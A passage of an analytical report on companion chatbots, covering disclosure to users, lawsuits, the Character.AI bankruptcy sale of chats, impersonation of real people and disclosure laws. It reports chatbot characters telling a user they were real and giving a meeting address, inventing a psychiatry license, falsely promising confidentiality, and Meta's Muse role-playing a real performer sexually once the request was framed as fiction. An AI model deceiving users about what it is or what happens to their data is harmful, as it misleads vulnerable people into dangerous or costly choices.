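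Many people could be at risk of such a mistake. Gausen and colleagues cite estimates that companion apps have hundreds of millions of users worldwide, and a figure from Character.AI of 20,000 queries per second. Neither figure measures what users think they are talking to. A useful survey would ask a random sample of companion users two separate questions, whether a human writes the replies and whether the character has feelings, because a user who knows that no human writes the replies can still believe the character has feelings.

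Characters can encourage that combination. A character on the companion service Nomi told Phillips that it knew it was "a Nomi", that it was aware of its existence and that it experienced emotions. An audit might reasonably count this as disclosure, but a user could come away knowing what kind of product it was and still believing that it could suffer.

Interviews and personal accounts are better than surveys at showing how people can be attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, though they can't measure how many people are affected. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour and Chang, 2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

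Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their AI companions often expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the companions' well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Another participant said that hers had suddenly come to seem less like a tool and more like a person. She still knew it was a machine, so a notice saying so would have told her nothing new.

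In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one user complained to an AI companion that it no longer sent "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems". Another confided personal troubles, then wrote of being sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Like the third student, these users knew they were talking to a machine and cared how it treated them.

### Whether labels and reminders work

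Interface labels have practical weaknesses even for preventing the first student's mistake. Gausen and colleagues point out that people stop noticing labels they see every day, some never look for them, and operators can leave them out. Phone calls also have no screen on which to show a label.

Experiments on trust provide indirect evidence. Diep cites one in which an authoritative style made people trust a chatbot more, and warning them beforehand that it might be inaccurate did not reduce that trust. The warning was about mistakes rather than identity, so the experiment doesn't show whether an "AI" label would work, but it is evidence against assuming that people adjust their trust just because they have read a true statement. The finding is also relevant to claimed credentials, as in the Pennsylvania case about a character called Emilie. A user can accept that a character is an AI and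 still think it has a professional's training, so a notice would have to deny the qualification explicitly.

The main objection to reminding companion users that they are talking to a machine is that they already know this. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo made this case in an opinion paper in February 2026, when some policies already required chatbots to give regular or constant reminders. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius thinks it is a mistake to assume that such reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. The interviews support that view. If knowing that a companion is artificial doesn't prevent attachment, hourly reminders probably won't either.

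Their second objection is that reminders could do harm. A lonely person who turns to a chatbot for support might feel lonelier if told that nobody is there. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk probably depends on the subject and may be lower in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message was about wanting to join the chatbot in its reality.

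The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The user who was sad about venting to an AI shows that knowing you are talking to a machine can hurt, but the sadness seems to have come from having no one else to talk to, and the user did not need a reminder to feel it. The young person's message shows that someone can want to cross the line between a chatbot's world and their own, but not that a reminder caused the wish. Laestadius herself calls finding the best way to remind people a critical research priority, which is a reason to test reminders before requiring them everywhere, and also not to abandon them yet.

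The objection also applies much more to scheduled reminders than to honest answers. Gausen and colleagues propose that a model should always say it is an AI when a user directly asks, but may otherwise stay in role. They separate identity from role, so a character could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you a human?" Under this rule, a reminder would not interrupt a lonely user during a painful conversation. Users who wanted the truth could still get it by asking, and it is hard to argue that withholding it from them would be kind.

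Honest answers on request would not help people who never ask, as Gausen and colleagues acknowledge. The *RealityTest* results suggest that this limitation is serious, since fewer than a third of participants asked outright even when their only task was to find out. A model would have to recognize that "Are you married?" may be a sincere question, though on a companion app it may be part of the role-play. A label reaches some of the users who don't ask, so the two methods work better together. The company behind the Socrates tutor would lose little by using both, because the lesson doesn't depend on anyone thinking that Socrates is human.

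Neither would do much for the third student, who confides in the tutor knowing it is a machine. Namvarpour and Chang recommend giving users control over what a companion remembers and over the limits of the relationship, and making it easier to leave. A company could also stop its characters from pleading for reassurance, since a user who knows that a companion is software can still find it hard to log off while it is asking whether she loves it.

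## Cases of users misled by chatbot characters

In an audit, a researcher asks a character whether it is human and records the answer, but does not observe what a user would do after receiving it. Court filings and news investigations describe what happened to particular people, and can show how a false answer led to harm. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because plaintiffs quote the worst exchanges from what may be months of conversation, and people do not sue over conversations that caused no harm.

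A user may mistake a character for a person, trust a false qualification, or believe that the conversation is private. Some users are harmed without making any of these mistakes, through attachment to a character or through what it tells them.

### "I'm REAL"

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet Big sis Billie, a chatbot character on Facebook Messenger. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, draws on interviews with his family and the full chat transcript, which they shared. Users create most of the characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta made this one, originally in collaboration with the model Kendall Jenner.

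The transcript is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the character soon began flirting with him. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. He was the first to suggest a visit, but when the character confessed romantic feelings, he proposed that they meet before going any further. It offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could go to New York instead, and repeatedly asked whether the character was real.

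The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When the user asked where it lived, it gave him a street address and a door code.

On the evening of March 25, he left for the train station with a suitcase, although his wife and daughter had spent the day trying to keep him at home. He fell near a parking lot, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

The transcript is good evidence that the character claimed to be real when sincerely asked. It is less certain that the claim caused the trip. Wongbandue had recently got lost in his own neighborhood and was waiting for a dementia screening, and he would not listen when his wife pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in New York. His daughter Julie thinks a truthful answer would probably have deterred him. The order of the messages supports her view, because he kept seeking reassurance and requested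 the address only after receiving it. But the flirting had drawn him in before he asked whether the character was real, so even this case partly involves emotional attachment.

Messenger displayed a line at the top of the chat stating that AI generated the messages, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under the character's name, and next to its picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to indicate that a profile is authentic. The chat was in the same inbox as Wongbandue's conversations with family and friends. Someone who downloads a companion app has chosen to talk to an AI character, but it isn't clear how Wongbandue came across this one.

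The day after his fall, while he was on life support, Julie looked at the messages and told her mother that Billie was an AI. Her mother asked, "It's a what?" Labeling a chatbot "AI" is of little use to people who don't know what the term means.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it allowed chatbots to tell users they were real people. It said that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be. Horwitz also saw Meta's internal standards for chatbot content, a document of more than 200 pages that did not restrict bots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed passages that had permitted romantic role-play with children, but kept those that allowed it with adults.

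Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tested Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. The characters often suggested meeting in person and assured the reporter that they were real. One invitation was to a real rooftop bar near Penn Station. These tests make it unlikely that the reply Wongbandue received was a fluke, but they don't measure how many other users received similar replies or believed them.

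### A psychiatrist with an invented license

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop Character.AI from practicing medicine without a license. The evidence in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) comes from one of the department's investigators. He opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character named Emilie from the many results. The character's description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

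The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practiced for seven years and to be registered in the UK. He asked whether it had a license in Pennsylvania. Emilie said yes, added that it had worked in Philadelphia for a while, and gave a license number that is not valid for practicing medicine in the state.

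There is little reason to doubt that this exchange took place. The investigator attested to the facts under penalty for false statements, and the state keeps the register of licenses. A model in Diep's audit had also invented medical training for itself.

Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Pennsylvania accuses the chatbots of deceiving users into thinking they are getting advice from a licensed professional. But the investigator knew he was talking to a chatbot, and the petition does not identify any user who was deceived. It doesn't have to, because Pennsylvania law forbids people without a license to present themselves as a doctor, and the state can seek an injunction without showing that the claim injured anyone.

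The petition also cites about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie by mid-April 2026. One person can account for many interactions, and the figure doesn't show how many users asked about a license or believed the answer. When Pennsylvania announced the suit, it referred to several characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, but the petition quotes only Emilie.

The source of the false claim is not obvious. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, and that user may have written more instructions than the public description shows. But the user could hardly have prepared a license number for whichever state an investigator might name, so the model almost certainly generated the false number during the conversation. Pennsylvania has sued only the company, arguing that it allows the character to present itself to the public as a doctor.

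The company could argue that Emilie is interactive fiction, since the description casts the user as a patient and the investigator had created a character of his own. That argument is reasonable for the offer of an assessment, which a reader could take as part of the scene, but much weaker for the claim to be licensed. A fictional patient doesn't need to know whether his psychiatrist may practice in the user's state, and anyone can check a license number against a real register.

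Character.AI's general defense is that it prominently informs users that its characters are not real people, as a spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 about another lawsuit. Such a notice does not deny Emilie's claim to hold a license.

It is unclear whether the Pennsylvania court has ruled. Character.AI's bankruptcy does not necessarily stop the suit, because US law generally lets states keep enforcing their regulations against a bankrupt company.

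### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the relationship as romantic and sexual and links it closely to a mental breakdown before his death. His mother sued, alleging that the chatbot caused his suicide. The company would not comment on the suit, but its spokesperson told Reuters that it had imposed safeguards on characters' interactions with children.

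In January 2026, Character.AI settled this suit and several others that accused it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. The settlement ended the case before a court decided whether the character contributed to Setzer's death or whether the company was responsible.

This case does not obviously involve a false belief like the one that led Wongbandue to go to the train station. A character from a television series is plainly fictional, although a boy of 14 could still wonder whether a person was writing its lines. The allegation concerns the relationship and what the character said in it. A truthful answer to "Are you human?" might have kept Wongbandue at home, but it would have done much less to protect a teenager who already knew the answer and was attached to the character anyway.

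According to Bradbury (2026), in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta formed a bond with a chatbot playing Hero, a character from the video game *Omori*, before she took her own life. Her family sued, alleging that the company's chatbots were partly responsible for her death.

These cases can't establish how dangerous Character.AI is. It had more than 20 million monthly users, and in a group that large some people would die by suicide every year even if the chatbots had no effect. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare young users with similar young people who didn't use the service. The conversations are better evidence than the number of deaths, because they can show whether a character discouraged a user from seeking help or made a crisis worse.

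The list of known cases is probably also incomplete. Wongbandue's family found no trace of his friend in New York in his calls and texts, and they opened Messenger only after checking those. A family that stopped looking sooner would not have known that a chatbot was involved.

### Kentucky's case against the whole product

Pennsylvania's petition concerns one character and one law, while the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on January 8, challenges the design of Character.AI as a whole. It names the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. Kentucky alleges that the product encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and exposes minors to sexual content. It also alleges that characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors give minors mental health advice without any professional degree.

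Kentucky argues that the product exploits children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones, and that parents have no effective way to protect them. But the complaint also covers sexual content, violence and weak age checks, so a ruling for Kentucky would not necessarily show that the confusion itself had hurt anyone.

Kentucky argues that the founders knew the risks, citing their earlier work at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that the company decided not to release because of safety concerns. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer described wanting to build Character.AI and "launch as fast as we can". His remark is good evidence of haste but weaker evidence that he foresaw injuries to children.

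Kentucky writes in its complaint that Character.AI promised in its marketing that its characters are "good at pretending to be real". The footnote leads to a help page, and the page's address gives the question it answers. A user's character has started speaking like a real person behind the keyboard, and the user wants to know whether people are watching the chats. In that context, the quotation reads more like an explanation for a worried user than a sales pitch. The page is still useful as evidence that users had this worry, since Character.AI apparently heard it often enough to publish an answer.

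The company's main response to criticism over children was to announce in October 2025, before the suit, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. Kentucky counters that a child can get around the restriction by entering a false birth date, and that Stories, a newer feature that remained open to minors, lets them set up explicit and violent scenarios between characters.

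### "Just between you and me"

Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a Character.AI character that posed as a therapist. It told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," and called this a promise. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, found the exchange in a court filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia. Bradbury quotes a US Justice Department filing in which another character says, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay."

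The role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues easily explains these lines. Therapists promise confidentiality, so a model that continues a therapist's side of a conversation is likely to promise it too. A human therapist has legal duties and controls her own notes, but the company stores the character's conversation and decides who can see it, so the character could not guarantee confidentiality.

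A user can know that a therapist character is software with no degree and still believe what it says about privacy. Software may even seem more discreet than a person, since it has no colleagues to tell. Gausen and colleagues propose that a model should always disclose that it is an AI when a user asks, but this would not correct a false belief about privacy.

An operator would need a separate rule that characters never promise confidentiality and always answer truthfully when users ask who can read their messages. The student who confides in the Socrates tutor every night already knows that it is software, and would learn more from an honest answer about where the messages go than from another reminder that Socrates is an AI.

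Neither recording shows how many users received such a promise, or whether anyone confided more because of it. People also tell chatbots intimate things without such a promise. The promise matters because of what the company did next with the conversations it had stored.

### The sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it sells its assets under court supervision. On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the app and its user data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré reports that the bidder was formed only the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Rijo (2026),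 in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, pointed out that the deal required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users agreeing again.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that more than 21 million US accounts are involved, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users may have several accounts, so these figures are not counts of people. They seem to come from the company, since Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces a similar total, through Kentucky's complaint, to Character.AI's own records.

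The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) details the objections. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor deletion requests, although the company had told consumers that it would not sell their personal information. The chats include conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged that user.

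In a statement published by Duncan (2026) as *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, complained that there was "nothing to stop the buyer from doing whatever it wants". The attorneys general mainly object to the written terms of a sale, which the judge can read. As opponents of the company, they naturally mention its most disturbing conversations, but their main objection doesn't depend on whether those conversations were typical.

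On December 2, the company published *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports the cash portion. The company denied selling user data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the platform, and that user information would move with it so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data would not transfer.

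That exclusion addresses much of the states' case, provided the company knows which of its users are children. If Kentucky is right about false birth dates, the account of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult could transfer with the rest, unless the company's other age checks caught it. The announcement offers adults less, describing the buyer as committed to high standards of safety and privacy but giving no specific terms on deletion or resale.

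The sale still needs the court's approval, with hearings due on December 7 and 8. The company expects to complete it around December 31. In the meantime, Bradbury notes, users can request a copy of their data and delete their accounts, though this helps only users who hear about the sale in time.

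## Cases of real people imitated without consent

A chatbot can harm someone who has never used it if its maker gives it that person's name. News reports and one lawsuit describe most of the known cases. These sources are fairly reliable on how each imitation was created and how its operator responded to complaints, but they cover only imitations that somebody noticed.

### Private people and the dead

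On October 2, 2024, Drew Crecente received a Google alert about his daughter Jennifer, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in Texas in 2006, when she was 18. The alert led to a Character.AI chatbot with her full name and yearbook photo. The chatbot's biography described her as a video game journalist, as if she were alive, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024).

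A Character.AI user had made the bot, which required only a name, a picture and a short description. Crecente did not know how long it had been online. A counter on the profile showed at least 69 chats, as Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot*. Crecente asked the company to delete the bot, keep its records on whoever had uploaded it and prevent anyone from making another. He got an automated reply with a case number. His brother Brian, who founded the video game site Kotaku, complained publicly on X, and an hour and a half later the company replied there that the bot broke its rules on impersonation and would be removed.

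The chatbot's biography didn't fit Jennifer at all. Her father suspected that an AI had written it and confused her with her uncle. But he told The Washington Post that the errors were beside the point, because it was distressing enough that a company would host, and perhaps earn money from, a chatbot with his murdered daughter's name.

Crecente complained that nobody had asked the family, and a more accurate bot would not have changed that. If Character.AI had corrected the profile instead of deleting it, the bot would have played a high school senior in Austin, perhaps with Jennifer's real tastes and friends, and her father would probably have found that worse. A living teacher, by contrast, has reason to want errors in her digital twin corrected, since she has to answer for them.

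The harm to him also didn't depend on fooling anyone. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, told Loh that the bot was "not quite impersonation", because it seemed clear that it was an AI, but that it was not a parody either.

Five months later, Megan Garcia, who was already suing Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, found a bot imitating him on the same platform. As Nolan (2025) reports in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*, her lawyers found several more with a simple search of the app. The bots used his name and picture, and some of their profiles and automated messages alluded to his attachment to an AI girlfriend. The lawyers said one offered calls in his voice. When Nolan wrote, a day after Garcia's discovery, three of the bots were gone and a fourth produced only an error message. It is unknown how long they had been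 online.

Character.AI said that it was adding to its blocklist, which is meant to stop users from creating such characters. It had also mentioned blocklists after the Crecente case. Garcia had sued in October 2024, so the company had every reason to know her son's name. Blocking his full name would have been easy, but variations are harder to block. One bot was called "Sewell", and banning that name would also stop a student from making a character of Anna Sewell, who wrote *Black Beauty*. To catch such cases, a platform would also have to check the pictures that users upload.

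The BBC had earlier found Character.AI bots imitating two British teenagers: Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16 by two other teenagers. Both deaths were widely reported, so the names should have been among the easiest to block. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at Mozilla, criticized the company for banning such bots but removing them only after someone they had hurt complained.

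In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. A bidder has since won the auction. If the court approves the sale, families will depend on the new owner to keep blocking the names on the current blocklists.

An AI can also stand in for a living private person. In August 2026, Miraflor reported in *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?* on a woman who thought she was chatting with a friend on TikTok, then discovered that she had been talking to an AI the entire time. Unlike the judges in the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, she had no warning that she might be talking to an impostor.

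### Celebrities and performers

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of bots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway. Users had made many of them with Meta's chatbot tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Swift.

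Reuters tested the bots for several weeks. The bots often insisted that they were the real stars, made sexual advances and suggested meeting. When the tester said he was single, one Swift bot proposed that they "write a love story" about him and a certain blonde singer. On request, bots imitating adult celebrities also produced realistic intimate images of those celebrities.

Meta said its employee had made the bots for product testing, but the employee's chatbots displayed a total of more than 10 million interactions with users. That total includes invented characters, such as a flirtatious librarian, so it doesn't show how many people talked to the imitation of Swift. Meta removed the employee's bots soon after Reuters began trying them, and deleted about a dozen celebrity bots shortly before Reuters published its report.

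Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed the lingerie images on poor enforcement of the company's rules but defended characters that carried a "parody" label. Some had no label, and even those that did were not clearly parodying anything. A parody usually exaggerates something about its target to make a point, but the Swift bots used her name and fame to flirt. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the bots transformed the stars' images into new work, which legal exceptions for imitation require.

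A year later, a user could get a similar imitation from Meta's chatbot Muse without a ready-made profile. Vanniall, an adult performer in New York, had heard from fans that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. As Cole (2026) describes in *No One Is Like This*, she posed as a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse declined to portray her as someone who never says no. When she suggested that it infer what she would agree to from her professional material, it again refused, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

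That states the principle well, but the model did not follow it. It would write an identical "fictional" version of Vanniall, and with light prompting the imitation accepted and escalated every sexual advance. The scenario resembled a real incident in which a drunk fan grabbed her at a convention and let go only when she mentioned security. International Business Times UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) adds that Muse generated images resembling real women.

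This kind of imitation is much harder to discover than the bot imitating Jennifer Crecente, which had a public page that Google could index and Character.AI could delete. Vanniall learned what Muse would do only by trying it herself, and any fan could start the same conversation in private. Since there is no profile to remove, protection depends on which roles the model will play, and calling the character fictional was enough to get around Muse's first refusals.

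### Writers sold as experts

Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly, launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025. According to the journalist Julia Angwin's complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), subscribers paying $12 a month could submit a text and watch the software search for suitable experts. It then displayed a line such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and placed short comments under her name beside particular passages. One comment advised the writer to "Lead with personal stake". Users could click for a longer suggestion that the software described as "inspired" by her, with a button to insert an example into the text.

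Grammarly's tool credited AI-generated feedback to real writers, including a woman whose permission its maker, Superhuman, had not asked for. The other names included Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* notes that some were little-known academics. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* quotes the company as saying that the imitations drew on publicly available information from other companies' language models.

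The feature ran for about seven months. In early March 2026, the journalist Casey Newton found his name among the experts and wrote about it in Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. Angwin learned from the article that Superhuman was using her name too. The company first offered to let experts opt out. But Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years long loathing of Grammarly* points out that writers could find out whether they were included only by using the tool until it suggested them, and that dead authors couldn't opt out. On March 11, Angwin filed a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature had used without consent. The same day, Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized and announced that the company would disable the feature.

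Mehrotra later defended the idea of naming the writers. *Sloppelgängers* recounts that when an interviewer asked him three times what the company should pay to use the interviewer's name, Mehrotra answered that people should get attribution when someone uses their work. Attribution normally credits people with what they wrote, but Expert Review credited Angwin with advice she had never given.

Platformer makes a better objection by asking whether Superhuman did anything that other AI companies don't. General chatbots have also learned from published writing, and many will edit a paragraph in Stephen King's style if a user asks. One difference is that this user supplies King's name and so knows where the idea came from. With Expert Review, Superhuman chose the experts, displayed their names and used them to sell subscriptions. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the choice,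 but it doesn't address the objection of a writer who opposes any imitation.

### Documented harms and feared ones

Families' distress is the best-documented harm because parents have described it themselves. Crecente was upset without ever talking to the bot. Sue Morris, who directs bereavement services at a Boston cancer institute, told Loh that unexpectedly seeing a dead relative's likeness can still be very upsetting many years later.

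An imitation can harm a person's dignity without fooling anyone. A realistic intimate image of Hathaway, or a version of Vanniall that cannot refuse, demeans the person it imitates even if everyone who sees or uses it knows it is artificial. Privacy is a less obvious problem in these two cases. Muse told Vanniall that it had no private details about her and drew on her public statements. The intimate details were invented, but she might still feel that a stranger was claiming to know how she behaves in private.

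The evidence of damage to reputation is weaker. Angwin said the suggestions under her name made sentences worse and more complex, according to *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). She argues in her complaint that a user who followed such advice and got a bad grade might blame her. That would hurt both of them, since the user would have trusted an opinion Angwin didn't hold. But the complaint doesn't identify such a user. The stronger claim is that she lost control over the commercial use of her name, which would be true even if all the advice had been excellent.

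Stalking is also feared but has not been documented as a result. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, told Reuters that fans might form romantic attachments to a bot that claims to be a star. Vanniall's experience makes this more believable, because some of her fans say they rehearse with chatbots and one fan assaulted her. There is no evidence that the man who grabbed her had rehearsed.

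Fraud harms people who never chose to talk to an imitation. In July 2026, Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (2026) reported that an account had taken dozens of a doctor's videos and used AI to give her an American accent and advertise hair products. Buyers who trusted her endorsement would have been misled, and the doctor could be blamed for products she had nothing to do with. *AI Is Put On Blast For Stealing Creators' Faces, Businesses Could Suffer* (Michelle, 2026) describes similar worries among online creators, who risk losing income and their reputations when scammers impersonate them. The doctor's case involved altered video rather than a role-playing agent, but an agent could make such a fraud more effective by answering hesitant buyers' questions in her name.

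### Satire, history and memorials

Imitating a real person without permission is sometimes defensible. A satirist might build a bot that imitates a prime minister by blaming every problem on the previous government. If such bots required consent, the politicians who most deserved mockery could refuse. But the satire is useful only if people know that the prime minister isn't the one speaking.

Teachers have a good case for imitating historical figures. Socrates cannot be asked for consent, and no living relative will be upset if a student debates virtue with an imitation of him. The Oscar Wilde bot that told Phillips it was human is more of a problem for users than for Wilde. A history teacher should still tell students which lines come from a source and which the model invented, because students could use a convincing but invented quotation in an essay.

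Other people want to be imitated. Daniel Dennett took part in the test of the model trained on his work. After the dispute over Expert Review, Mehrotra promised to give experts real control over how, or whether, they are represented. Such permission needs limits, because a novelist who licenses her name for writing advice has not agreed to let an imitation of her flirt with subscribers. Muse made much the same distinction about Vanniall but later abandoned it.

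Permission from the person imitated also does little to protect users from deception. Meta originally developed the persona behind its chatbot Big sis Billie with Kendall Jenner, but a variant of it told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real person.

Families sometimes ask for imitations of the dead. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that build them from emails, photos and voice recordings for relatives and friends to talk to. These bots may use much the same technology as one like Jennifer's, but the family has chosen them and knows when they will appear. It is harder to know what the dead person would have wanted, especially if they died before such bots existed. A widow may find comfort in a copy of her husband that he would have hated. The case is much easier if he asked for the copy himself, though his children may still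 not want to talk to it.

### Consent, labels and a ban on living people

A platform could try to separate acceptable imitations from harmful ones with a single rule. It could require consent from the person, or from the family if the person is dead. It could require a clear label that the character is artificial, or it could ban imitations of living people. Applied strictly, the three rules would give these results:

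| Imitation | Consent required | Label required | Living people banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Crecente's bot | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flirting Taylor Swift bot | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Expert Review | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden for living writers only |
| Satire of a prime minister | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Socrates tutor | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
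| Memorial bot that the dead person requested | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A rule that only requires a label would permit everything in the table once the operator added one. Such a rule is still worth having because it may keep users from mistaking a character for a person. But it does not help Crecente or Angwin, and Jennifer's profile already called her an "AI character".

A ban on bots that imitate living people would not cover the cases that seem worst. Jennifer Crecente, Sewell Setzer, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey were all dead when users made bots of them, so the ban would have left all of those bots online. It would also stop living writers from authorizing bots of themselves.

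Requiring consent comes closest to the right rule, but it wrongly excludes two kinds of imitation, which suggest two exceptions. The first would cover people who died so long ago that nobody alive knew them, such as Socrates and Wilde. Eighteen years after Jennifer's death was plainly too soon for her father. The second would cover satire of public figures. It would have to be narrow, or any company could call a flirting celebrity bot a parody, as Meta did. A reasonable test is whether the bot comments on something the person has done in public. That would allow the satirical prime minister bot but not a Taylor Swift bot that invites strangers to her tour bus.

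Under that rule, the company with the Socrates tutor could keep Socrates but would need the philosophy teacher's permission to copy her. It could not avoid asking by labeling the copy as AI, or by slightly changing its name and calling it fictional. Even with permission, it would have to tell students that she wasn't writing the replies.

### How many people have been imitated

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of the bots that imitate real people on any of these platforms. Character.AI told Nolan that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day, but it didn't estimate how many were real people. Angwin's complaint puts the number of experts on a single product in the hundreds. Reuters found dozens of celebrity bots on Meta's services, which is a minimum because its reporters could only count those they came across.

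Users had 69 chats with the bot imitating Jennifer Crecente, compared with more than 20 million for popular characters (Thalen, *AI company allowed user to generate interactive character based on murdered teen*). A bot can devastate a family even if hardly anyone uses it, and a platform that moderates its most popular characters first would probably reach such a bot last.

The known cases also came to light through people with unusual means of finding or publicizing them. Crecente had an alert on his daughter's name because he ran a nonprofit in her memory, and his brother had almost 31,000 followers. Garcia had lawyers who were already investigating the company. Crecente worried about families without "a brother who has a background as a journalist". The cases don't show how many such families there are, or how many bots the blocklists stopped before anyone saw them.

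Researchers could estimate some of this by drawing one random sample of names from news reports about crime victims and another from lists of public figures, then searching each platform for them. They could record how many bots they found, how old the bots were, and whether the platform removed them after a complaint from an ordinary account. This method would miss bots with altered names. It would also miss private role-plays like the one Vanniall tested, which only the operator can count.

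## Laws and platform rules on disclosure and impersonation

Since November 2025, laws in New York, California, China and the European Union have begun to require companies to tell users that a chatbot is a machine. Laws against impersonation are mostly older, and their drafters had advertisements, recordings and faked videos in mind. A text-only chatbot can imitate a living teacher without breaking either kind of law if its operator labels it as AI, because it doesn't use her face or voice.

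### Who must tell users that they are talking to a machine

The table compares four notice rules in force in December 2026. Each requires the company that offers the service, not the user who writes a character, to give the notice.

| Law | In force since | Who must get a notice | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Everyone, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
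| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled; all known minors | No set time; every three hours for known minors | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, if higher |
| New York companion law | November 5, 2025 | Everyone | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Up to $15,000 per day |
| China's interim measures | July 15, 2026 | Everyone | No set time; usage reminder every two hours | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

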